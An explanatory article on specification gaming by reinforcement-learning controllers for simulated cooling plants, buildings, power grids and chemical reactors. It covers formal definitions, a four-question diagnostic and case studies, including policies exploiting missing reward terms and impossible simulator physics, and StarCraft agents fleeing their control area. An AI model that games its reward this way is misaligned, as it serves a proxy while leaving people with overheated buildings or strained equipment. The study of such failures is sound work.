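# Specification gaming by reinforcement-learning controllers in simulated industrial processes

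## How a controller is trained on a simulated plant, and what specification gaming is

Reinforcement learning produces a control rule, called a policy, by trial and error. A program tries commands, receives a score for the result, called a reward, and adjusts the policy so that commands that led to high rewards become more likely. Engineers have tried the method on cooling plants, buildings, chemical units and power grids. They usually train the policy on a simulated plant, where a bad command can't damage real equipment. Specification gaming is one way this training goes wrong. The policy earns a high reward as the designers defined it but fails to do what they wanted.

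### A chilled-water plant and its layers of control

A chilled-water plant, which cools a large building or a campus, is a convenient example because several research groups have applied reinforcement learning to one. It has two loops of water. The first carries cold water to the building's air handlers and returns it warm. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine with a compressor, moves the heat from that water into the second loop, which carries it to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes it. Pumps and fans move the water and air, but the chillers use the most electricity.

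Several layers of control sit on top of this machinery, and it matters a good deal which of them a learned policy replaces. Closest to the equipment are feedback loops. Each loop has a setpoint, a target value such as 48 °F for the water leaving the chiller, and moves one actuator to bring the measured value towards it. If the water reads 50 °F, the loop speeds up the compressor. The usual form is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which computes its output from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. (In buildings the third term is mostly unused, as Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, point out, because heating and cooling equipment responds slowly.)

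In an ordinary building, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations sits above the loops, choosing their setpoints and deciding how many chillers to run. It runs on the building management system (BMS), the computer system that gathers sensor readings and sends commands to the equipment; an industrial site uses a plant control system instead. Most learned controllers for cooling plants take over this supervisory job and leave the loops unchanged. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on two working chiller plants. Every five minutes it issued twelve values, a mix of setpoints and on/off decisions. Over three-month trials, one site used about 9% less energy than under the existing rules and the other used 13% less.

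Reinforcement learning can also be used at lower levels of the control system. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four roles for it: tuning the gains of an existing PID loop, replacing the loop, working alongside a controller that plans with a model of the plant, and supplying setpoints. A policy that supplies setpoints can set the water temperature far too high, but a conventional loop still governs how the compressor brings the water to that temperature. A policy that replaces the loop controls the valve or motor directly.

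Two more safeguards stand between a setpoint and the machinery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in the plants Luo and colleagues used, the BMS ran safety checks on each command and could change it before passing it on, and that control went back to the Sequence of Operations when no available command was safe. Interlocks are simpler and act more directly on the equipment, stopping a machine when some condition fails, whatever the setpoint. For one of its chiller lines, the manufacturer Trane requires flow switches on both water circuits, wired in series with the pump interlocks. Trane's *Are flow switches required for both the evaporator and condenser water loops?* states that the switches must stop the compressor, or keep it from starting, if the water flow drops below a minimum. More hazardous processes add a safety instrumented system, with its own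 sensors, logic and actuators.

A simulator includes these protective layers only if someone models them, and often no one does. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant simulator built at DeepMind whose list of main components includes PID controllers but no interlocks.

### One pass through the training loop

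That simulator is well enough documented to follow a single training step from end to end.

At the start of the step, the simulator outputs fourteen kinds of measurement, including the building's heat load, the outdoor temperature and humidity, the temperature of the water going out to the building and coming back, and the power each compressor draws. The policy, a neural network with three layers of 256 units, takes these measurements and outputs numbers between −1 and 1, which the software rescales into commands. The full set has eight commands, including the number of chillers (0 to 3), the temperature of the water leaving the chillers (40 to 75 °F), and the flow of condenser water (10 to 200 kg per second).

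The simulated PID loops then chase the new setpoints while the solver advances the plant by five minutes. Formulas fitted to data from a real facility supply the power consumption. Pump and fan power, for instance, rises with the cube of speed, so doubling a pump's speed costs eight times the power. At the end of the five minutes the software adds up the power W that the whole system is drawing and computes the reward:

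r = 1 / (W/α + 1)

The constant α is about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. The reward for a step is 0.5 if the plant draws 1,000 kW, 0.67 if it draws 500 kW, and the maximum of 1 if it draws nothing.

The last part of each step is the update. In the algorithms that Chervonyi and colleagues tested, a second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given command in a given situation. The algorithm corrects the critic using the rewards actually received, then shifts the policy's weights towards commands that the critic predicts will bring more reward. An episode lasts ten steps, or fifty simulated minutes, after which the simulator resets. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (often with later rewards counted a little less). If the policy crosses certain limits, the episode ends immediately. Since every step in this set-up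 gives a positive reward, the policy then loses all the reward it would have collected in the remaining steps.

The formula for r doesn't include whether the building is cool. Chervonyi and colleagues make use of this in their easiest task, which has no limits on temperature, so the best policy is to run zero chillers. When the choice was zero or one, all three of their algorithms found that policy in about 100 training steps. A second easy task lets the policy choose the water temperature, and the best choice is the warmest setting available. These are warm-up exercises with known answers, but if the same reward were used to control an occupied building, the same policy would be a textbook failure. The harder tasks prevent it by adding limits. In one of them, choosing zero or three chillers ends the episode, and the supply water has to stay within a set range. Only one of the three algorithms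 learned the best policy for that task.

Luo and colleagues divided the work the same way on their real plants. Their reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, and everything else the owners cared about had to be written as constraints, 59 on the commands and 24 on the resulting measurements. These were hard to write because a facility manager could immediately judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but could not easily list all the unacceptable ones in advance. The specification that the policy trains on omits any unacceptable situation missing from that list.

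### Why developers use simulators at all

A live plant produces data slowly. Luo and colleagues took one reading every five minutes, or around 300 samples a day, while the facility's managers expected the controller to match the existing rules within a few weeks. The data is also narrow, because exploration means trying commands whose effects are still unknown, and Chervonyi and colleagues note that a controller on a real plant has to do this cautiously to avoid overheating a critical facility. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already listed safe exploration as a research problem.

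Simulation removes both limits. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained a controller for a plant with a chilled-water storage tank over 100,000 simulated hours, or more than eleven years of operation. Their training runs took between 9 and 25 minutes on a laptop. The DeepMind simulator is much slower, taking about ten seconds to compute each five-minute step, but it still runs about thirty times faster than real time, and no real building overheats during training.

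However, the policy is now fitted to the simulator, including its errors. Chervonyi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks against real data were not exhaustive. Luo and colleagues had no simulator and trained on the plants' own records, which avoids this problem but creates others.

### Specification gaming and its two sources

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its best-known example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the trained policy flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. Many papers call this behaviour "reward hacking", a term that Amodei and colleagues brought into the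 safety literature.

Specification gaming involves no intent, and it can occur even when the learning algorithm works perfectly. A policy has access only to the reward, not to the designers' purpose, so a bug that raises the reward is, from the agent's side, "simply how the environment works", as Amodei and colleagues put it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed. Industrial plants are a particular concern, according to Amodei and colleagues, because a system that directly controls a process can do damage that people are not in a position to correct, whereas one that only makes recommendations has limited power to do harm.

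Specification gaming can arise from a flaw in the reward or in the simulated plant. A reward flaw is a term, weight or omission that rewards an unwanted operating state, such as the missing cooling term in the formula above. A simulator flaw is an error or omission in the modelled plant that has the same effect. Zhao and colleagues report an observed case of a simulator flaw involving free cooling, which normally means running a plant in cold weather with the compressors off. Some versions of their models contained physically impossible sources of free cooling, which the agent quickly found and exploited. They mention this in a single sentence and do not describe the commands involved. Their report is decent evidence of how readily training finds such errors, but it provides no evidence about danger to equipment.

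Reward flaws and simulator flaws have different effects once a policy leaves the simulator. With a reward flaw, the unwanted state also scores well on the real plant, so the measured reward stays high while the building warms up. With a simulator flaw, the gain disappears because the real physics does not produce it, but the controller still sends the equipment the command meant to achieve it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, that fixing a reward flaw generally requires changing the reward, while fixing a simulator flaw generally requires changing the environment.

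They also call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and the plant cases support this. Zhao and colleagues found that their modelling errors became obvious immediately when they reported, for every controller, how much of the required cooling had not been delivered and how warm the supply water had become. A developer could correct the physics or penalize the policy for undelivered cooling, and either change would probably have removed much of the incentive. Whether the flaw was in the physics or the reward depends partly on which one the developer chooses to fix, because the reward and the simulated plant jointly specify the task. Krakovna and colleagues go further and count the training environment as part of the specification, which makes a simulator bug another wrong assumption about the task, most likely one that never occurred to the designer.

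### The formal version

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Suppose there is a true reward, which captures what the designers want, and a proxy reward, which is what they wrote down. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

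In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Take the DeepMind reward with made-up power figures. Policy π runs one chiller, and the plant draws 600 kW; policy π′ runs none, and the pumps and fans draw 100 kW. Over ten steps π earns 6.25 and π′ earns 9.09. Anyone who wants the building cooled ranks them the other way round, so the reward is hackable. (The same inequality with the reward held fixed, and a modelled plant set against the real one, gives the definition of an exploitable model in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).)

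Leaving something out of the reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that gains a counted room can lose at most the one uncounted room, which leaves the owner no worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Roughly, an omission is harmless when all the omitted things together are worth no more than any single thing that remains. A reward for a cooling system that counts electricity but omits cooling is far from meeting this condition.

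The robot chooses from a short list of policies, and for any finite list some useful unhackable proxy exists. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose commands at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and constant rewards, which give the controller nothing to learn from. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each command in each state. When two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

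By this standard practically every reward in industrial control is hackable, so the label is a poor reason to condemn any particular one. It means that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine demonstrations in which researchers deliberately used faulty proxy rewards, and the true reward fell in five of them. In four the behaviour changed abruptly as the models grew more capable, so a reward that was harmless with a small network may not stay harmless with a larger one.

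*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which makes the definition easier to apply to a plant. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true return than the base policy. For a cooling plant, the obvious base policy is the Sequence of Operations already running there. Under this definition, a learned controller that saves less energy than it did in simulation is not hacking if it still serves the building better than the old rules. A controller that cuts the electricity bill by letting the building overheat is hacking if the owners care more about the overheating than the savings.

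## Deciding whether a reported failure is specification gaming

Reports of odd controller behaviour rarely include a diagnosis. A policy that holds a setpoint at its lowest value all day, or whose simulated episodes repeatedly end early, may be gaming its specification. It may also have learned nothing yet, the odd command may be the right one, or the test may be so easy that almost any policy passes it. The distinction matters because closing a loophole that the policy never used leaves the actual fault in place.

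Four questions separate most of these cases:

1. Does the suspect behaviour earn more of the written reward than the intended behaviour would?
2. Does it persist once training has converged, meaning that further training no longer changes the score?
3. Does a measure of the real goal, logged separately from the reward, get worse?
4. Can a simple scripted policy reproduce the behaviour and its score?

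A failure is specification gaming only if the controller's reward rose while its performance on the real goal got worse. These are the two conditions in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. Checking whether the behavior persists and comparing it with the scripted policy help to rule out other explanations.

### Answering the four questions

An agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners is a clear case of specification gaming. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

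For a plant, the comparison means running the suspect policy and the existing control rules through the same simulator and scoring both with the written reward. If the existing rules score higher, the policy has failed even at the task as written. The score has to be the one the algorithm maximised, which is easy to get wrong. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step, and Li and Zhang (2026) found in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* that sbsim, Google's open-source building simulator, applied a factor of 0.9 on top of the learning software's 0.99. With the combined factor of 0.891, a reward one hour ahead counts for about 25% of its undiscounted value instead of 89%. A behaviour whose benefit shows only over a whole day, such as warming a building before people arrive, can therefore score worse in training even if it earns a higher daily total.

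Whether a failure persists matters because policies issue some commands at random while they learn. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced a sudden drop in their power-grid controller's reward, about 4,100 scenarios into a test, to one random exploratory command. A behaviour that the reward supports should continue after the random commands stop. But a policy stuck on a bad solution will also keep repeating it, so persistence alone is weak evidence of specification gaming.

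The reward curve doesn't show whether performance on the real goal has suffered, because it rises in either case. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers whose stories Dharna and colleagues collected, recalls training agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and the team thought training was working until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

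A separate log from the same simulator may not reveal the simulator's errors. If a simulated building stays cool for a physically impossible reason, a simulated thermometer will still show a comfortable temperature. Ruling out such an error requires measurements from the real plant or from a second model that doesn't share it.

A scripted policy is a few lines of code with no learning, such as "always choose the lowest setting". If it earns the same high reward as the trained policy, the explanation is in the task rather than a quirk of the neural network. Li and Zhang recommend reporting this kind of baseline. Failing to find such a script is weaker evidence, because some exploits are too intricate to write by hand.

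### Three labels for the evidence

A convincing account of gaming can rest on one of three kinds of evidence. In an observed case, a source reports that a trained controller exploited a flaw, such as the impossible free cooling that Zhao and colleagues found in their models. In a constructed demonstration, researchers built the flaw on purpose to show its effect, as with the nine faulty rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. An inferred hazard is a documented flaw that no source reports a controller exploiting. For example, Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) state in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* that the sbsim reward leaves out indoor air quality, but they don't report a policy that saved energy by letting the air go stale.

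The labels describe how a problem is known, not how dangerous it is. An observed case may involve only a wrong energy figure, while an inferred hazard could involve a pressure vessel. The labels do limit what a reader can conclude. A constructed demonstration proves that training can find a given flaw once it exists, but gives little evidence of how often developers leave one in by accident. In an inferred hazard, the flaw is real, but it is unknown whether training would find it. Someone could find out by training a controller and logging the neglected quantity.

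These labels apply only to gaming. The next three cases are not gaming, although each could easily be mistaken for it in a short summary.

### An office building at its lowest settings

The cheapest way to run the sbsim office building looks like a malfunction. The simulator models a real two-storey building in Mountain View, California, with 126 separately controlled zones. Every five minutes the policy chooses two setpoints, one for the air that the air handler supplies (12 to 27 °C) and one for the hot water from the boiler (37 to 82 °C). The reward is

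r = 0.2 C₁ − 0.4 C₂ − 0.4 C₃

C₁ measures comfort on a scale from −1 to 0, and is 0 when every occupied zone is within its temperature band. C₂ is the energy cost and C₃ is the carbon emission, both scaled from 0 to 1.

Li and Zhang wrote a policy that sets both setpoints to their lowest values at every step, whatever the time or weather. On a simulated July day it cost $35.51, against $41.27 for the building's ordinary schedule. A reader who remembers the chilled-water policy that saved power by running no chillers will suspect specification gaming, and the answers to three of the four questions seem to confirm it.

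The lowest settings earn more reward than the schedule because they use less energy and emit less carbon (19.55 kg of CO₂ against 22.82), while the comfort term is at its maximum for both. They also persist under better training, which leads towards them. A learned policy that started with an empty memory ended at $35.57 a day, six cents above the lowest-settings script. The standard recipe first fills the memory with 1,440 examples from the schedule, which keeps the water at 77 °C during working hours. Policies trained that way stopped at about $37.20. The lowest-settings policy is already a script, so no separate one is needed to reproduce the behaviour.

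Li and Zhang logged comfort violations separately from cost and found none, so the policy was not gaming the specification. With outdoor temperatures between 15 and 20 °C, sunshine and the heat stored in the building kept the rooms within their comfort band without active heating. Almost all of the remaining cost, $35.44 of the $35.51, was electricity for equipment the policy could not switch off, such as fans and pumps. The lowest settings were right for that day. Lowering the minimum water temperature by another 10 °C saved only three cents more.

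This verdict covers mild weather only. The developers calibrated the simulator on data from 10 to 13 July 2023, a few days after the simulated date of 6 July, so the comfort figure is reasonably trustworthy in those conditions. Li and Zhang expect their result to hold only while the outdoor temperature is within about 5 to 10 °C of the setpoint. In a colder climate the boiler has to run. A policy that learned from July alone and kept the same settings in January would leave people cold, but the comfort term would reflect that, so this would be a failure to generalise rather than specification gaming. The comfort term is also zero whenever the rooms are empty, however cold they get. This is an inferred hazard, and the study otherwise contains no gaming.

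### A grid controller that kept losing the grid

Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, trained a policy to keep a simulated power grid running. The grid was the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test case with 14 substations and 20 lines. The policy redirects power by changing which of two metal bars inside a substation each line, generator and load connects to. It cannot change how much power is generated or used. A line trips if its current stays above the rating for three steps in a row, or exceeds 1.5 times the rating once. Its current then shifts to other lines, which may trip in turn.

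The reward was +1 for every five-minute step, and −1 if the episode ended unexpectedly because a load or generator became disconnected or the power-flow equations had no solution. A full episode lasted 2,000 steps, about a week. After 5,000 training episodes, the policy could not keep the grid running for more than 50 steps, or roughly four hours.

Comparing the rewards rules out that the policy learned to end episodes early to escape a penalty, as policies in other settings have, though a short summary of this result might suggest it. Surviving 50 steps earns about 48 points, while surviving the week earns 2,000. Discounting narrows the gap but cannot reverse it, because every extra step adds a positive reward. At the factor of 0.95 that the team reports for its later agents, the two totals are about 18 and 20. A few lines of code could easily black out a grid too, but that would not support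 the case for gaming, because the script would earn as little as the learned policy did.

The failure also went away with better training. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues attributed it to duplicate commands, badly scaled and overlapping measurements, and a reward that gave no signal as a line approached its limit. Swapping the two bars in a substation leaves every flow unchanged, so they halved the commands from 312 to 156. They also cut the measurements from 438 to 164 and replaced the reward with one that adds up the spare capacity on every line. After another run of 5,000 episodes, the policy lasted more than 200 steps in a few scenarios. A later version, trained in stages of increasing difficulty, completed 120 of 150 test weeks.

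The new reward could mislead a reader into inferring specification gaming, because researchers often rewrite a reward after finding a loophole in the old one. Here the team argues that both rewards have the same best policy and that the new one is only easier to learn from. The argument is informal, but the old reward plainly never favoured a short episode.

Their staged training is also a reason to judge the finished policy rather than one taken midway through training. In the first stage the simulated lines never tripped, however overloaded they were, although the reward still penalised the overload. Logs from that stage could show a grid operating above its limits, which would look like a simulator exploit to anyone who didn't know about the stages.

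### A voltage controller with two answers

Diao and colleagues built a controller called Grid Mind for a different task on the same 14-bus grid. It must bring the voltage at every bus to within 5% of the nominal value by choosing one of five voltage setpoints for each of five generators, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible commands. After several hundred training scenarios, the controller fixed most voltage problems in fewer than two commands, even with a line out of service. Diao and colleagues wrote that good performance on many unseen scenarios is a reason to trust such a model more in live use, though their design also had human operators check each command first.

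Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, reproduced the experiment as closely as they could. With every line in service, their policy solved all 5,000 new test scenarios. They then examined its commands and found that it used only two of the 3,125 available. Each was a fixed set of voltages, and one or the other worked in every scenario.

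A fixed, lower set of voltages is enough to correct every scenario in the original experiment. The experiment varied each load between 80% and 120% of its normal value, and in that range the voltages on this grid never fall too low. Every scenario starts with voltages that are too high because three of the generators have initial setpoints above the upper limit.

None of this is gaming. The fixed answers earned full reward, but a skilled controller would have earned the same, so the policy's lack of skill gained it nothing. All the voltages ended up in range, so the real goal didn't suffer either. The problem is that the scripted policy, a table with two entries, would also have got a perfect score, so the score is no evidence that the network can read the state of a grid and respond to it.

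The weakness was clearer in harder scenarios, each with one line out of service, where Thayer and Overbye's copy succeeded 83.8% of the time. If its first command failed, it sometimes repeated that command, or cycled through the same sequence, until the episode ended. The repetition earned penalties throughout, which suggests it was not specification gaming. The likely cause is that a policy with no memory sends the same command whenever it receives the same measurements.

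They then built a much harder test, with total load from 60% to 140% of normal, randomly chosen generators running, random starting voltages and one line missing. Among scenarios that began with a voltage out of range, the best of their newly trained policies fixed 36.2%, random commands fixed 16.5%, and a script that adjusts the generator electrically nearest to the worst voltage fixed 40.8%. They suspect the script's result is close to the physical limit for those scenarios. Much of the learned policies' success came from a rule that barred repeated commands. Without that rule, the same set-up fixed only 11.6%.

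An easy test can miss gaming as well as a lack of skill, because the policy may never encounter conditions in which exploiting a flaw in the specification would increase its reward. A perfect score on a narrow set of scenarios is weak evidence of either skill or the absence of gaming.

### Why the catalogues contain so few plants

General catalogues of specification gaming contain few industrial cases. The best known is Victoria Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, whose familiar entries come from games and simulated robots. In one, an agent trained inside a learned model of the game Doom found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing.

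The collection by Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, contains 26 anecdotes from more than 100 researchers. Only one concerns a physical plant, an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The collection also mentions the work by Luo and colleagues on industrial cooling, as a success.

The reactor is a tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. In an interview that the collection quotes, Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, recalls that the trained controller held the plasma stable with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared that something would eventually break. The team retrained the controller without those coils, and it still controlled the plasma.

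This counts as an observed case, with a reservation. The strain was a real drawback that the controller's objective left out, and the behaviour also occurred on real equipment. But Riedmiller gives no scores for the two strategies, so it isn't clear that using the extra coils earned more reward than not using them. He also doesn't report any damage.

That only one of the 26 anecdotes involves a plant is weak evidence about how often gaming happens in industry, because of how the anecdotes were collected. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers mostly pass such stories on by word of mouth, and 16 of their 26 accounts had not been recorded before. They found accounts by posting a call on social media and in their own networks, and by approaching people who had told them a good story before, for instance at a conference. Engineers who tune chillers are unlikely to be in those networks. Krakovna's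 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, also depends partly on submissions, and received a batch of new ones after a burst of public attention. Both methods favour surprising, easily told stories over ones like a cooling plant whose simulated water was two degrees too warm.

Researchers probably miss some cases in their own work. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects essay by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, describes how researchers can be so proud when a computer solves a task at all that they fail to notice the solution makes no sense. Lambert's contribution to Krakovna's list, a simulated running robot, first became famous as an entertaining video.

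Results from industry can also be hard for outsiders to check. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that research on building control often relies on proprietary data and expensive closed simulators. Thayer and Overbye could discover the two fixed answers only because the 14-bus grid is public and they rebuilt the whole experiment. A developer who catches an exploit during training also has little reason to write it up, because it looks like an ordinary bug, the fix may take an afternoon, and the published paper describes the corrected simulator. Zhao and colleagues gave their free-cooling bug one sentence, and most such bugs are likely to get less.

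## Reward terms that pay for the wrong operating state

A reward function usually fits on a few lines, so an engineer can check much of it by hand before training starts. The engineer ignores what the reward is meant to achieve, works out which operating state scores highest, and then considers what real equipment would do in that state. The sizes of the weights and penalties also need to be calculated, because a term that is too small can do as much harm as a missing one.

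Most of the evidence for these flaws comes from this kind of pencil-and-paper analysis. Studies of chemical reactors, wastewater pumping, microgrids (small local power networks) and emergency power cuts contain many rewards with visible gaps, but hardly any reports of a trained policy exploiting one. No such report has come to light for the Tennessee Eastman process either, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark in control engineering. The version in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables, so a reward that scores only a handful of them leaves most of the plant unscored. The lack of reports is weak evidence that policies don't exploit these gaps, because a study that omits a quantity from the reward may well omit it from the results.

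### No term for the cooling

The simplest flaw is a missing term, as in the energy-only task from DeepMind's cooling simulator. Its reward, 1/(W/α + 1), depends only on the plant's power draw W, and Chervonyi and colleagues list "use 0 chillers" as the optimal policy.

On a real plant, this policy would stop the compressors while the pumps kept circulating water, because the simulator's command set doesn't allow the last pump to be switched off. The water would warm up until it no longer removed any heat. Idling wouldn't damage the compressors, but an office cooled by the plant would become unpleasant, and a room full of servers could overheat. The developers left temperature out of the task on purpose, so this is a constructed demonstration.

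The remedy is to limit the temperature of the supply water. In DeepMind's software, each limit can have a soft value, beyond which the reward falls, and a hard value, beyond which the episode ends. The hard limit made the task harder to learn, and Chervonyi and colleagues trained with 100 parallel copies of the simulator instead of 10. Ending the episode deters violations only because the rewards here are positive. If the reward were negative at every step, the same rule could encourage the controller to exceed the limit, since ending the episode would stop further losses.

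### One sensor out of many

A narrow reward scores something the designers want but leaves out the rest of the plant. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, trained a policy to handle a fault in a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The pressure of the incoming ethylene jumps to 120% of normal, which disturbs the pressure in a vaporizer. Once a minute for 30 minutes, the policy chooses a setpoint for the PID loop that controls this pressure. Its reward for each step is

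r = max(0, 1 − a|s − σ|)

where s is the vaporizer pressure, σ is its normal value and a is 50. A perfect episode scores 30. The learned policy brought the pressure back to normal within a few minutes, whereas the standard PID control had not settled after 30.

The policy received seven sensor readings from that part of the plant, but the reward used only one. It left out the liquid level in the vaporizer, the ethylene flow, the size of the setpoint swings and everything in the plant's seven other sections. A fast recovery could have disturbed any of these, or left them all in better shape than the slow one did, since a steady vaporizer helps the units downstream. Kubosawa and colleagues report no harm, and holding the pressure was the stated goal, so any disturbance is at most an inferred hazard. An easy way to check would be to replay the learned procedure in the same simulator and plot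 the unscored variables beside those from the PID run. In their design, a human operator also decides whether to adopt the procedure.

The formula also stops distinguishing between deviations once they are large enough. The normal pressure on the plot is 0.784, and if the reward uses the same units, it reaches zero once the pressure is 0.02 away, or about 2.6%. Beyond that point, a small excess and a dangerous one receive the same score. The reward in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) has a similar flat region. Its level term gives a fixed bonus while the tank level is between 3 and 7.2 metres and a fixed penalty otherwise, so a level just outside that range is penalised as much as an overflow. A penalty that grows with the distance from the limit removes the flat region, but the designer has to choose how steeply it grows.

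Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a narrow reward in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes. They trained one policy to keep the concentration in a stirred reactor at its setpoint, and another to do the same with a penalty for any temperature outside 321 to 327 K. The first policy broke the temperature limits as it overshot each new setpoint, with a violation probability of 0.0727, compared with 0.0003 for the second. (They define this as a share of episodes, but 7.27% of the 50 runs they plot is not a whole number, so it may be a share of time steps.) They designed the experiment to demonstrate this contrast. On a real reactor, the consequences would depend on whether the limits protect product quality, the vessel itself or something else.

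The penalised policy scored slightly lower than an ideal model-based controller, by 0.016 on a normalised scale, and Bloor and colleagues concluded that it was more cautious than necessary. The ideal controller always stayed within the limits, so good tracking and a safe temperature were compatible.

### Weights as exchange rates

When a reward adds up several terms, the weights determine how much of one the policy should give up for another. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, used a typical reward for heating and cooling eight simulated zones in Morocco:

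r = −ω λ_E P − (1 − ω) λ_T Σ c(T_i)

P is the power used, and c(T_i) is the number of degrees by which zone i is outside the 20–26 °C band. The weight ω means little on its own because its effect depends on the scaling constants λ_E and λ_T. The ratio (1 − ω)λ_T / (ωλ_E) is more useful for an audit because it gives the power saving that offsets one zone being one degree outside the band. The building's owner can say whether that trade-off is acceptable, but would struggle to judge ω.

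Two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, produced very different policies. PPO used 2.4% less energy than the building's rule-based control and left at least one zone outside the comfort band 15.4% of the time. SAC used 27.6% less energy but left at least one zone outside the band 37.8% of the time. The figure for the rule-based control was 46.6%, so by these totals SAC improved both energy use and comfort.

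The totals hide one bad room. Under SAC, Zone 6 accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the band in a year, against a median of 4,513 across the zones. No zone can have been outside the band for more than 37.8% of the year, or about 3,300 hours, so Zone 6 must have averaged at least 3.2 °C beyond the limit whenever it was out. It is a room of 16 square metres that holds up to eight people, more than any other zone. The reward adds the zones together and counts a degree the same in a crowded room as in an empty one, so savings elsewhere can pay for one very uncomfortable room. (Some rewards ignore empty rooms altogether, as sbsim's comfort term does.)

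Gaming is an inferred hazard here. Ziadi and colleagues attribute the problem to the SAC policy's failure to anticipate how quickly a crowded room heats up, which would be a lack of skill. Calling it gaming would require evidence that neglecting Zone 6 earned more reward than keeping it comfortable, and the energy and comfort totals don't show whether it did.

The obvious remedy is to give comfort more weight. Ziadi and colleagues retrained the PPO policy with ω = 0.01 and then calculated how far the temperatures could move in one step. They certified that all eight zones would stay within the band, with 2 °C to spare, although the calculation relies on sensitivities estimated from simulated data. However, this weighting almost removes the energy term from the reward, and saving energy was half the reason for training the policy. Scoring only the worst zone would be a more targeted change,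 but the policy would then get no reward for improving the others.

Weights can also vary over time. The reward for a stirred reactor in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a factor that grows from 0 to 1 during the episode, (e^(αt/T) − 1)/(e^α − 1), with α = 5. The factor is 0.004 a tenth of the way through and 0.076 at the halfway point. It was meant to emphasise steady running, but it leaves early swings in concentration almost unpenalised, and start-up is the riskiest period on some real reactors. The trained policy gave smoother control than the method it was compared with, so this hazard too is only inferred. A fixed limit on early swings would address it, but might slow the start.

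A case from a working system shows how hard it can be to tell whether the reward weights are at fault. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Germany. The network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two units that generate both heat and electricity. The reward combined financial cost with penalties for temperature errors, for switching equipment on and for short running times, and its designers set the weights with reference to the existing rules. Both in simulation and in the factory, the policy kept the heat store constantly active, often switched it between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat-and-power unit.

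The constant cycling of the store looks like gaming, and a penalty for switching equipment on may well miss a store that is always on and only changes direction. Lademann and colleagues, however, point to missing forecasts of demand and prices, the reward weights, and discounting that undervalued later savings. They add that the cycling made the network more stable. In the factory, supply temperatures fell short of target by 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C under the old rules, and the policy's reward was much lower (−297 against −95). The policy was penalised for this shortfall, so the shortfall was not gaming. The cycling could also cause extra wear on valves and pumps, though this is an inference.

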